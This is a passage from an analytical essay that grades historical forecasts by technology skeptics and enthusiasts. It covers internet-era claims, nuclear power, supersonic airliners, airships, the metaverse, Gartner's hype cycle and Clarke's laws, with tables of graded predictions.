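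Data from the next few years counted against his view. A gain that depended on the business cycle should have faded in a recession, but Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show productivity growing 2.7% in the recession year of 2001 and 4.3% in 2002. The slowdown after 2005 then supported him, and Gordon and Sayed (2022), in *A New Interpretation of Productivity Growth Dynamics*, called 2010–19 the slowest decade for productivity growth in American history. Growth has since recovered, but only to its average since 1947. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports 2.1% a year since late 2019.

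The internet and computers therefore contributed to about nine years of fast growth, whereas Gordon credits the great inventions with about 60 years. He was right by that test, but official output leaves out much of what people get free. *How much is social media worth* cites an estimate that eBay buyers gained $7 billion in 2003 beyond what they paid. That was only about 0.06% of American output, but many free services could add up to much more. Gordon replied that the older inventions had also brought large unmeasured benefits. He suggested asking people in Houston to choose between air conditioning and the internet, but he assumed their answer without surveying anyone.

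Some of his side predictions fared worse. He thought computers had probably delivered their greatest benefits at least a decade earlier, which is hard to defend after smartphones and AI. He also wrote that trucks "will always need at least one driver", but mines have used driverless haul trucks since about 2008.

### Borders and the long boom

Enthusiasts often made their boldest claims about politics and economics. Negroponte said only that the nation-state may go away, but others were more certain. In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, co-founder of an online civil liberties group, published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". He told governments that internet users had no reason to fear their methods of enforcement. He also wrote that the "guard posts" countries such as China were building at their digital borders might hold for a while but would eventually fail.

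Governments did have ways to enforce their rules online. American courts forced the music-sharing service Napster to shut down in 2001, and China has filtered foreign websites for more than two decades. Barlow was protesting against an American law that restricted indecent material online. The Supreme Court, one of the institutions he had declared powerless, gave his cause a victory by striking down those restrictions in 1997. His claim that governments had no moral right to rule the internet is not a forecast, so it is not graded here.

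In July 1997 *Wired* magazine published "The Long Boom", in which Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden promised 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment. They wrote that the world economy could eventually double every dozen years, which requires growth of 5.9% a year. The world economy has grown at about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 24 years. The article also described people landing on Mars in 2020. Schwartz and Leyden presented it as a scenario, and in a sidebar they listed ten things that could spoil it, including a new cold war with China, terrorism, soaring energy prices and a pandemic. All four of these later happened in some form.

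### Traffic doubling every 100 days

In the late 1990s, many people believed that internet traffic was doubling about every three months. In *off-topic*, a summary for network engineers, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko linked the claim of doubling every 100 days to the telephone company WorldCom and its subsidiary UUNet, which ran the largest internet backbone. Reed Hundt, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. Odlyzko, then at AT&T, found in *Internet growth myths* that nobody had published hard data to support such claims.

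*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) compiled the available figures on internet traffic. Until the end of 1994, the government-funded backbone carried nearly all American internet traffic, and its operators measured that traffic precisely. Commercial companies then took over and, according to the research group CAIDA, would not release their data, so the later figures are estimates.

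| December of | Traffic on US backbones (terabytes a month) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |

Internet traffic grew about 92-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, doubling every 112 days on average. The popular claim about traffic growth was therefore nearly true for those two years, when traffic grew almost tenfold a year. Before and after that, traffic only about doubled each year.

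| After | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.6 times | 2 times | 6 |
| 2 years | 158 times | 4 times | 39 |
| 3 years | 1,980 times | 8 times | about 250 |

A company that planned its network on the faster rate would expect about 250 times too much traffic after three years. Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, it would have reached about five million bits a second, day and night, for each of 150 million American users by the end of 2000. Most people still connected through modems that could receive no more than 56,000 bits a second.

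Moore had also extrapolated from a few years of rapid growth, but he had checked whether existing methods could sustain it. Those who repeated the traffic claim relied on two exceptional years. Earlier modem growth was a warning against such extrapolation. The number of modems in America grew about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970, and at that rate there would have been 200 billion by 2000.

A related belief was that customers would quickly use any capacity a company built. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled its link to America and announced that usage in the afternoons was already reaching about 90% of the new capacity. But its own statistics showed that total traffic had risen by less than a third, and that the busier direction was running at about 35% of capacity on working days.

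The writer George Gilder gave investors a theory to support these beliefs. In *Telecosm* (2000) he argued that bandwidth, the rate at which a network can carry data, would become so abundant that people could waste it. He was right, and people now leave videos streaming when nobody is watching. He also predicted that bandwidth would double about every six months, growing at least three times as fast as computing power, but over the long run it has grown much more slowly than that.

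Telephone companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, and engineers learned to send many colours of light down each strand, which multiplied its capacity. According to Coffman and Odlyzko, the telecom crash of 2000 came when investors realised that the capacity built and under construction far exceeded demand. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans and was one of Gilder's favourites, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after an accounting fraud. The mistaken growth rate was one of several causes of the crash. Another was that new competitors had built parallel networks with borrowed money.

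Coffman and Odlyzko measured internet traffic more accurately than they predicted it. They thought it could keep doubling each year until 2010, but growth slowed to around 50% a year well before then. They also thought streaming audio and video were unlikely to dominate traffic, but video now makes up most of it.

The best-known forecast of the boom in share prices came from James Glassman and Kevin Hassett's *Dow 36,000* (1999). A share that pays a dividend D, growing at a rate g, is worth

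D / (r − g)

to investors who require a return r. If the dividend is $1, g is 5% and r is 7%, the share is worth $50. If investors will accept 5.5%, it is worth $200. Glassman and Hassett argued that shares are no riskier than government bonds over the long run, so investors should accept a bond-like return and the Dow Jones index should rise from about 10,000 to 36,000. They called early 2005 a sensible target date, which implied gains of about 27% a year. Investors went on demanding more than bonds paid, and the index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021. It had reached about 53,700 by early November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026), so an investor who held on would have done well, but the forecast was almost 17 years late.

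### The Elon and Pew archive

Elon University's archive offers a broader sample than these famous cases. Elon built it with the Pew Internet & American Life Project and modeled it on a 1983 study of early forecasts about the telephone. It holds more than 4,000 predictions made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. The compilers searched news databases and other publications, and recorded each prediction's author, date, topic and source.

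The archive's entries aren't graded, so it doesn't provide a hit rate. Counting them would also overweight some articles. Elon University files Metcalfe's arguments about capacity, video, investors and web pages as separate predictions, although they all come from one column. The compilers' biography of Metcalfe mentions that he ate his words, so they also knew how some predictions had turned out.

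A scorer could address the first two problems by drawing articles at random and grading one prediction from each. If 50 of 100 predictions were correct, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. That would be precise enough to distinguish a good record from a poor one, but not two groups with similar scores.

### Grades

Skeptics were right on three of 19 claims and enthusiasts on two of nine gradable ones. As before, neither figure is a base rate. Metcalfe counts once because all his reasons supported the same forecast. Both of the enthusiasts' correct claims were among their three about uptake. Skeptics were right on one of seven uptake claims, which was a measurement of current growth.

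| Side | Who | When | Claim | Kind | Stated confidence | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | Stoll | 1995 | No online database will replace the daily newspaper | Uptake | "The truth is" | Most readers moved online | Wrong |
| Skeptic | Stoll | 1995 | People will not soon buy books and newspapers online | Uptake | "Uh, sure" | Amazon opened that July | Wrong |
| Skeptic | Stoll | 1995 | Shopping will not move from shops to networks | Uptake | "Baloney" | About a sixth of retail sales did | Partly right |
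| Skeptic | Stoll | 1995 | Software cannot replace a competent teacher | Effect | Flat | Schools still depend on teachers | Right |
| Skeptic | Stoll | 1995 | No network will change how government works | Effect | Flat | Taxes and many services moved online | Wrong |
| Skeptic | Stoll | 1995 | Without editors, users cannot tell what is worth reading | Effect | Flat | Search improved; unreliable information remained | Partly right |
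| Skeptic | Stoll | 1995 | Video on demand will remain a dream | Uptake | Flat | Streaming became ordinary | Wrong |
| Skeptic | Metcalfe | 1995 | The internet will collapse in 1996 | Timing | Flat; promised to eat the column | Some large outages, no collapse | Wrong |
| Skeptic | Krugman | 1998 | Productivity growth will drop sharply that year | Effect | Flat | It rose to 3.1% | Wrong |
| Skeptic | Krugman | 1998 | The internet's growth will slow drastically | Uptake | Flat | Traffic kept doubling each year | Wrong |
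| Skeptic | Krugman | 1998 | By 2005 its economic effect will be no greater than the fax machine's | Effect | "it will become clear" | It contributed to a productivity surge | Wrong |
| Skeptic | Krugman | 1998 | Computing jobs will decline, and "information economy" will sound silly | Effect | Flat | Jobs fell, then recovered | Partly right |
| Skeptic | Gordon | 2000 | The internet falls short of the great inventions | Effect | Flat | Nine years of fast growth against about 60 | Right |
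| Skeptic | Gordon | 2000 | Part of the productivity surge is temporary | Effect | "must be" | It faded, but only after 2004 | Partly right |
| Skeptic | Gordon | 2000 | Computers' greatest benefits are in the past | Effect | "likely" | Smartphones and AI followed | Wrong |
| Skeptic | Gordon | 2000 | Trucks will always need a driver | Feasibility | "always" | Driverless trucks in mines from about 2008 | Wrong |
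| Skeptic | Coffman and Odlyzko | 2001 | Traffic is doubling yearly, not every three months | Uptake | Estimates with ranges | Supported by the available data | Right |
| Skeptic | Coffman and Odlyzko | 2001 | Yearly doubling will last until 2010 | Timing | "reasonable arguments" | Growth slowed to about 50% a year | Partly right |
| Skeptic | Coffman and Odlyzko | 2001 | Streaming will not dominate traffic | Uptake | "not likely" | Video is most of it | Wrong |
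| Enthusiast | Negroponte | 1995 | People will soon buy books and newspapers online | Uptake | "soon", as Stoll reported | They did | Right |
| Enthusiast | Negroponte | 1995 | Video on demand will replace rented cassettes by 2005 | Timing | Flat | Some years later | Wrong |
| Enthusiast | Negroponte | 1995 | The nation-state may go away | Effect | "may", no date | Nation-states remain | Ungradable |
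| Enthusiast | Barlow | 1996 | Governments cannot enforce their laws online | Feasibility | Flat | They do | Wrong |
| Enthusiast | Barlow | 1996 | National barriers online will not work for long | Feasibility | Flat | China's have lasted over 20 years | Wrong |
| Enthusiast | Schwartz and Leyden | 1997 | 25 years of worldwide prosperity | Effect | Flat in the headline, a scenario in the text | Severe recessions in 2008–09 and 2020 | Wrong |
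| Enthusiast | Glassman and Hassett | 1999 | The Dow will reach 36,000 by early 2005 | Timing | "sensible target date" | November 2021 | Wrong |
| Enthusiast | Gilder | 2000 | Bandwidth will be abundant enough to waste | Uptake | Flat | It is | Right |
| Enthusiast | Gilder | 2000 | Bandwidth will double about every six months | Timing | Flat | Much slower over the long run | Wrong |
| Enthusiast | Hundt | 2000 | Traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999 | Uptake | Flat | It doubled in about a year | Wrong |

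## Promised technologies that fell short

The aeroplane, the electric light, the computer and the internet all worked, so anyone who said they couldn't was bound to be wrong. Nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter", supersonic airliners, passenger airships and the metaverse all disappointed their promoters. Choosing failures favours the skeptics, so these four cases can't give a hit rate either. But they can show whether the skeptics were right for the reasons they gave.

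### Electricity too cheap to meter

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers it was "not too much to expect" that their children would have electricity too cheap to meter. He also forecast an end to great regional famines, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives.

Strauss clearly meant power from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms used in commercial reactors, though people still argue about this. A few days after the speech, reporters asked him about power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He repeated the promise and said the day might be "close at hand". In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, argued that he had probably meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, but couldn't say so. Fusion was a secret AEC research programme at the time of the speech, and Strauss championed it. The historian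 Thomas Wellock found no evidence for the trade group's claim in Strauss's papers, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*. When Strauss could finally discuss fusion, in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. He had told the science writers that he was predicting as a private person and not for the AEC.

The electricity companies were the skeptics. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the promise "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for a fifth of a $10 bill, free fuel reduces the bill only to $8, because customers still have to pay for power stations, wires and staff.

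This reason was sound. Nuclear fuel did become cheap, and it now costs American plants less than one cent per kilowatt-hour. Homes paid about 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1954 and about 16 cents in 2024, which is roughly half the 1954 price after inflation. Their electricity is still metered. High fixed costs don't strictly require a meter, since broadband companies also have high fixed costs and charge a flat monthly price. But unmetered homes would use far more electricity, which would require more power stations, as with Steinmetz's similar forecast. Strauss had compared electricity to water, which many homes then received unmetered. New York began metering its homes' water in the late 1980s.

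American utilities did not foresee how expensive nuclear plants would become. They ordered about 250 reactors and later cancelled about half. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have around 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104. The two newest reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion against an early estimate of $14 billion. Nuclear power fell far short of the commission's forecast but still became a major source of American electricity, producing nearly a fifth of the total.

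Atlantic Council (2018) points out that much of the rest of Strauss's forecast came true. That assessment is generous on famine. A famine that began in China five years after the speech killed tens of millions of people, although large famines later became rarer.

### Supersonic airliners

In 1959 a British government committee estimated that airlines worldwide might buy 150 to 500 supersonic airliners, and urged Britain to start work immediately so that other countries would not capture the market. Two years later Douglas Aircraft publicised a design for an airliner that would fly at three times the speed of sound, possibly by 1970. According to AirVectors, an aviation history site, Douglas expected to sell hundreds. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later forecast a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990.

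Much of the American enthusiasm for a supersonic airliner came from fear of Concorde, which Britain and France were building together. According to Mel Horwitch, who studied the American programme, FAA head Najeeb Halaby warned President Kennedy in a 1962 report that a successful Concorde would eliminate over 50,000 American jobs and that a president might "conceivably" have to fly in a foreign aircraft. In June 1963, the day after Pan Am's move to buy Concordes became known, Kennedy called for a "commercially successful" American rival (*Going Nowhere Fast*, *Invention & Technology*). *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, says the programme's backers in industry and government generally saw supersonic flight as the next inevitable step in commercial aviation.

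In March 1969 a panel led by the physicist Richard Garwin advised the Nixon administration to withdraw its support for the American supersonic transport (SST). The panel doubted that the aircraft would be profitable and objected to its sonic boom and airport noise. Nixon continued the project, but Congress ended it in March 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* counts 20 Concordes and 17 Soviet Tu-144s, together about 7% of the number the FAA had forecast. Six of the Concordes never carried passengers, and British Airways and Air France acquired seven each at far below the list price.

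The panel was right about the sonic boom, the shock wave that an aircraft flying faster than sound trails along the ground. In 1964 the FAA had tested public tolerance with 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City, and by the end 27% of residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out many of the most valuable routes.

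It was also right about the economics. In level flight, the engines have to overcome a drag of

D = W / (L/D ratio)

where W is the aircraft's weight and the L/D ratio is its lift divided by its drag. The ratio was about 7 for Concorde at cruising speed and about 17 for a Boeing 747, so each tonne of Concorde needed about 2.4 times the thrust. Concorde had about 100 seats and burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747 with nearly four times as many. Return fares reached $12,000 or more. The FAA had asked in 1963 for an aircraft that would be at least as economical as existing jets, and nobody came close to building one.

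In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston warned that the exhaust from a fleet of 500 supersonic transports could destroy much of the ozone layer. The fleet never existed, so his forecast can't be graded.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market policy institute, blames Concorde's failure on governments that pursued prestige rather than customers. That explains the subsidies, but several private airlines also reserved places in the queue for the aircraft. They expected speed to attract passengers, as it had when jets replaced propeller aircraft, and did not expect the extra speed to require so much fuel.

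### Passenger airships

In December 1929 Al Smith announced that the Empire State Building, which his company was about to build, would have a mooring mast for airships. The company's directors expected airship lines across the Atlantic, the Pacific and the American continent relatively soon.

They had good reasons. The German *Graf Zeppelin* had flown around the world that summer, and no aeroplane could yet carry paying passengers across an ocean. The scaling law that Newcomb had used against aeroplanes also favours airships. Doubling an airship's dimensions gives it eight times the gas and lift, but only about four times the drag at the same speed.

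The British naval architect E. F. Spanner argued in several books in the late 1920s that airships were structurally weak and a poor investment. In October 1930 the British airship *R101* crashed in France on its way to India, killing 48 of the 54 people aboard, and Britain gave up on airships. Germany continued to fly them, and the *Hindenburg* carried about 2,800 passengers in 1936, its only full year of service. It burned in New Jersey the following May, killing 36 people. No regular airship service has crossed the Atlantic since.

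Spanner's argument about safety was only partly right. The *Graf Zeppelin* flew more than a million miles without killing a passenger, and helium would have removed the risk of a hydrogen fire, but the United States controlled the supply and refused to sell it to Germany. His commercial objection was stronger. The *Hindenburg* took two to three days to cross the Atlantic, and a one-way ticket cost $400 in 1936. In 1939 Pan American's flying boats made the trip in about a day for $375, so an airship line would have lost most of its passengers even with a perfect safety record.

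### The metaverse

In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta to signal that its future lay in the metaverse, a shared virtual world where people would meet, work and shop. The following February the research firm Gartner (2022) predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day there and 30% of the world's organisations would have products ready for it. But Gartner cautioned companies against investing heavily in any one metaverse, because it was too early to know which would last.

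A quarter of the world's people is about two billion, but Meta's virtual world, Horizon Worlds, never had more than a few hundred thousand users, according to NDTV's *Meta to Shut Down Horizon Worlds Virtual Reality Platform by June* (2026). Meta decided to make it mainly a phone app, though some of its worlds would stay open on headsets, according to a correction in Road to VR's *Meta is Permanently Shuttering the VR Version of 'Horizon Worlds' in June* (2026). Gartner's definition covered any device, so a generous scorer might include games such as Roblox, which had more than 100 million daily users in 2025. That is still under 2% of humanity, and Roblox is a separate game, whereas Gartner had expected a single environment for shopping, work and classes.

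TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) reported that Reality Labs, Meta's division for virtual reality and smart glasses, had lost nearly $88 billion by mid-2026. In the next quarter it took in $443 million and lost another $4.13 billion, according to Yang Liang (2026) of the Chinese news site DoNews. Some of that money went into glasses that people do buy, so not all of it was spent on the metaverse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in the company's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that Reality Labs was now focused on AI assistants too.

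Bennett (2022), in *Gartner falls for metaverse hype*, mocked Gartner's forecast and said Facebook was using the metaverse to distract people from its damaged reputation. He may have been right about the motive, but companies with bad motives can still make popular products. John Carmack, a consulting engineer at Meta who wanted a metaverse, gave a better reason for doubt in October 2021. He worried that thousands of people could spend years on a grand design that added little to what users did with their headsets, which is close to what happened.

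### Grades

| Side | Who | When | Claim | Kind | Stated confidence | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | Strauss | 1954 | Home electricity too cheap to meter | Uptake | "not too much to expect" | Homes still have meters | Wrong |
| Skeptic | Cleveland Electric Illuminating | 1950s | Cheap nuclear fuel will not make electricity too cheap to meter | Uptake | "a myth" | Fuel became cheap; bills remained | Right |
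| Enthusiast | Douglas Aircraft | 1961 | Airlines will buy hundreds of supersonic airliners | Uptake | A forecast | 37 built, including prototypes | Wrong |
| Enthusiast | FAA | 1960s | A market for about 500 by 1990 | Uptake | A forecast | Same | Wrong |
| Skeptic | Garwin's panel | 1969 | Supersonic airliners will not pay | Uptake | Firm advice to withdraw | Two subsidised airlines flew 14 | Right |
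| Skeptic | Johnston | 1971 | 500 aircraft could badly damage the ozone layer | Effect | "could" | No such fleet | Ungradable |
| Enthusiast | Smith's company | 1929 | Airship lines across oceans and the continent soon | Timing | Belief, "comparatively short time" | A few seasons of Atlantic service | Wrong |
| Skeptic | Spanner | Late 1920s | Airships are too weak and too costly | Feasibility and uptake | Flat | Some flew safely; aeroplanes won the passengers | Partly right |
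| Skeptic | Carmack | 2021 | Building a metaverse may take years and add little | Uptake | A worry | Few users | Right |
| Enthusiast | Gartner | 2022 | 25% of people an hour a day by 2026 | Uptake | Flat | Far fewer | Wrong |
| Enthusiast | Gartner | 2022 | 30% of organisations with products ready by 2026 | Uptake | Flat | Nobody defined "ready" | Ungradable |

Engineers built working versions of all four technologies, but they fell short of their promises because of high costs and weak demand. Regulation also held back supersonic flight. In the best skeptical arguments, critics accepted that the technology could be built but asked who would pay for it. Aircraft makers made the same argument against the $700 family plane in 1933.

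### The hype cycle

Gartner also publishes the best-known account of how such promises usually unfold, the "hype cycle", which its analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Mullany, 2016) describes how a new technology emerges, expectations climb to a peak and then fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and practical adoption then grows gradually. The height of the curve represents expectations, not sales or performance. Gartner's analysts place each technology on it using stock market activity, media mentions and clients' enquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*.

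Fenn later described a backlash that lasts "until somebody gets it right, often Apple, and then mass adoption". Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022), which quotes Fenn, notes the criticism that this implies every overhyped technology eventually finds a market. Gartner now says that some technologies "fall off along the way". It also says that technologies often take three to five years to go through the cycle, but one of its analysts told The Irish Times that it can take 10 to 30. By the analyst's estimate, a technology could disappoint people for fifteen years and still fit the hype cycle.

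There is decent evidence that expectations rise and fall. Floortje Alkemade and Roald Suurs analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands from 2000 to 2008 and found signs of a hype cycle in all three fuels they followed. Shi and Herniman (2023) describe that work in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* and complain that academic studies have done little more than confirm that hype exists. They also point out that there is no settled measure of "expectation". Patents, news stories and web searches can peak at different times.

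Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies place each one on a path from early hype through disappointment to recovery. Mullany reviewed the charts, which had featured more than 200 technologies by 2016. He found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that had then moved through the stages more or less in order. These included cloud computing, 3D printing and electronic ink. More than 50 technologies appeared in only one year. Gartner also missed successes. Gerard points out that the smartphone first appeared in 2006, already on the upward slope, with no earlier peak.

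The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies complete the whole path. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not rise again. If both figures describe the same group, half of all the technologies enter the trough, with 20% recovering and 30% staying there. The Economist did not say how many of the half that never entered the trough succeeded, so the share that reached widespread use could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Quoting the one-in-five figure as a success rate leaves out every technology that succeeded without a crash.

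The classifications are uncertain. Mullany counted cloud computing among the few technologies that followed the hype cycle, while The Economist gave it as an example of one that skipped both the euphoria and the bust. 3D printing is also hard to classify, because factories use it widely but most households never bought a printer.

"Do not rise again" can also mean only "have not risen yet". The Economist listed AI as a technology that had been through repeated slumps without reaching the final stage, and noted that research interest was still declining as late as 2020. Funk (2019), in *What's Behind Technological Hype*, attributed the losses of ride-hailing and office-sharing companies, among others, to extreme hype. Ride-hailing companies had lost more than $7 billion in 2018 alone. In 2023 the office-sharing company WeWork went bankrupt, but Uber made its first annual operating profit,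 so scoring both as failures in 2019 would have been wrong about Uber.

### Why nobody has an agreed count

Gartner chooses technologies that interest its corporate clients, which leaves out most of medicine, energy and transport. Even within computing, the chart Mullany studied was a small selection. In 2005 it was one of 68 Gartner charts that together covered more than 1,600 technologies and trends, according to Out-Law News (2005). The chart omits inventions that failed before any analyst noticed them, which makes success look more common than it is, though omitting successes that Gartner overlooked has the opposite effect. A technology may also disappear from the chart because it died out, merged with another, or became too ordinary to mention.

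A proper count of promised technologies that fell short would need a list drawn up before anyone knew the results, and no such list covers more than a few fields. It would also need a deadline, a standard of success, and rules for what counts as one technology. The metaverse, for example, could be one failure or several products, some of which sell well. Kahn and Wiener's list, with its 45% pass rate, comes closest, but it covers only what they thought very likely.

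The choice of standard probably affects the success rate most. Nuclear power is a success if the test is widespread use, but a failure if the test is Strauss's promise of electricity too cheap to meter. Concorde carried passengers for 27 years but never came near its forecast sales. Grading the technology will usually give a higher success rate than grading its promoters' claims, and an investor, a regulator and a historian may each have good reason to prefer a different standard.

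## Where the reasoning of each side went wrong

The combined grades for the aeroplane, the electric light, the computer and the internet show which kinds of claim each side scored worst on.

| Kind of claim | Skeptics right | Enthusiasts right |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 1 of 17 | 4 of 9 |
| Timing | 1 of 5 | 3 of 13 |
| Uptake | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Effect | 5 of 13 | 1 of 7 |

All four technologies worked, so skeptics were bound to do badly on feasibility, and these totals are not base rates. For the promised technologies that fell short, skeptics were right on three of the four claims that could be graded, and enthusiasts were right on none of five. A few people also strongly affect the totals, with Newcomb alone making four of the skeptics' feasibility mistakes.

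Still, skeptics were worst at predicting whether something could be built and best at predicting what it would change, which was the enthusiasts' weakest area. *Futurism's Track Record*, an online essay, reports a similar impression from reading many old predictions. It argues that educated opinion almost always underrates what will be feasible, and that futurists judge feasibility much better but tend to expect things too early and have little idea which products will sell or how society will change.

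### Skeptics' mistakes

The costliest mistake was to treat a limit of current designs as a law of nature. Newcomb's scaling law held only for copies of one machine flying at one speed, and Preece's rule only for lamps of low resistance. The astronomer William Pickering did the same a few years after the first flights. He pointed out that the power needed to push a machine through the air grows with the cube of its speed:

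P = ½ρv³A

The power needed to overcome air resistance is proportional to the density of the air, the cube of the speed, and the drag area, which combines the machine's size with how streamlined it is. If 30 horsepower gives 40 miles an hour, then 100 miles an hour takes 30 × 2.5³, or about 470 horsepower. Pickering saw no hope of competing with cars or locomotives for speed using the devices of the day. But he kept the drag area fixed in his calculation, and designers could reduce it. In 1912 a streamlined French monoplane passed 100 miles an hour with well under half the power he had calculated. He could have found the error by checking which terms in the formula a designer could change.

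Other skeptics judged a technology by its first version, as Stoll did when he complained about poor screens and the lack of a safe way to pay online. A useful test for each fault is whether someone could profit from fixing it and whether it is already shrinking. The weight of steam engines, for example, was falling fast years before Newcomb wrote.

Skeptics also assumed that present uses and prices would last. Hartree counted the computers Britain needed for scientific calculation, at a time when few people could afford them for anything else. William Orton of Western Union made a similar mistake when he turned down Bell's telephone. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026), his company had more than 7,000 offices and carried nearly 20 million telegrams in 1876, over 300% more than a decade earlier. Those figures gave no sign that customers wanted something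 else. But a telephone, unlike a telegraph, didn't need a trained operator at each end, so Orton could have asked which people who had never had a telegraph would use a telephone.

Caslon Analytics reports that in 1981 the consultancy McKinsey expected fewer than a million Americans to have mobile phones in 2001, when about 130 million did. The first hand-held model cost almost $4,000 in 1984. Even a rough estimate of demand at a tenth of that price would have shown McKinsey how much its forecast depended on phones staying expensive.

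Finally, some skeptics inferred from a long run of failures that success was impossible. Newcomb compared flight to squaring the circle. He could have tested the comparison by checking whether recent attempts had come closer than old ones. Circle-squarers had never come any closer to an exact construction, whereas Langley's models had already flown.

### Clarke's two failures and his first law

In 1962 Arthur C. Clarke sorted skeptics' mistakes into two kinds. A "failure of nerve" happens when people have all the relevant facts but don't accept the conclusion (chapter reprinted as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions*, 2017). A "failure of imagination" happens when people reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for the undiscovered facts that matter (chapter reprinted as *Arthur C. Clarke*, 2017).

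Arthur C. Clarke's examples of failures of nerve include a calculation that Professor A. W. Bickerton published in 1926 against sending a projectile to the Moon. At 7 miles a second, the speed needed to escape the earth, each gram carries 15,180 calories of energy, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. Bickerton concluded that the explosive could not even lift itself away from the earth, so the idea was "basically impossible". But a rocket burns its fuel and leaves it behind, so the fuel does not have to escape the earth. On Bickerton's own figures, a little over ten grams of fuel contain enough energy for one gram of cargo. A real rocket needs much more because it also has to lift its tanks and unburnt fuel, but that is an engineering problem, and a Soviet rocket hit the Moon in 1959.

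In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a return trip to the Moon would need a million tons at take-off for each pound of cargo. Arthur C. Clarke put the true figure at about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed a wasteful route and acceleration so gentle that the rocket would use most of its fuel working against gravity. He could have checked these assumptions against the better methods that the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had published some twenty years earlier.

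The skeptics in Clarke's examples of a failure of imagination are harder to blame. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever know what stars are made of. Within a few decades, astronomers had identified elements in stars using the spectroscope, which splits starlight into its colours. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, mocked people who hoped to get useful power from it. He died in 1937, and scientists achieved a nuclear chain reaction five years later.

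Clarke went too far when he said no scientist could have predicted the simple devices that uranium fission made possible. The physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on a chain reaction in 1934, before anyone had discovered fission. He didn't know which element would work, but he saw that one might. Clarke's distinction between failures of nerve and failures of imagination is still useful. A skeptic can guard against the first by reading the specialists and checking assumptions, but the only protection against the second is to say "not by any known means" instead of "never".

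In his first law, Clarke claimed that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and "very probably wrong" when he says it is impossible.

Arthur C. Clarke's first law says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. Clarke's cases can't support the second half because he chose things that later worked. Choosing things that never worked would support the opposite law. In 1775, for example, the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and it has been right about every one since. The record on the first half is mixed. Langley was right that mechanical flight was possible, and Kelvin was right that copper wires could carry power from Niagara for hundreds of miles,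 but Tesla was wrong about sending power through the earth.

Some of Clarke's cases are also weaker than he made them look. He repeated the doubtful line about Edison's lamp being unworthy of practical men, and he said that all the experts except Edison dismissed electric light in the home, although Parliament's scientific witnesses had been hopeful about it. He also criticised Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research, for telling senators in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years". The first intercontinental missile flew in August 1957, and nearly twelve years is a reasonable meaning of "many", though Clarke could fairly complain that the Pentagon neglected rockets in the meantime.

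Clarke also concluded that anything theoretically possible will happen "if it is desired greatly enough". Nobody can test this, because if an invention never arrives, one can always say that people didn't want it enough. Clarke still made enthusiasts' mistakes. In an article of about 1970, he rightly expected satellites to end separate charges for long-distance calls, but he also thought that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001 and that the city was doomed.

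### Enthusiasts' mistakes

Many enthusiasts assumed that a technology would spread because it could be built. The forecast of 500 supersonic airliners is an example. The forecasters could have compared the cost per passenger with that of the best existing aircraft, and allowed for improvements in those aircraft.

A forecast of a technology's effects is unreliable if it depends on a wrong forecast of uptake. In 1946 the sociologist William Ogburn predicted, according to Caslon Analytics, that aviation would slightly reduce births because some families would have fewer children so they could afford an aeroplane. Few families bought one, and American births rose sharply that year.

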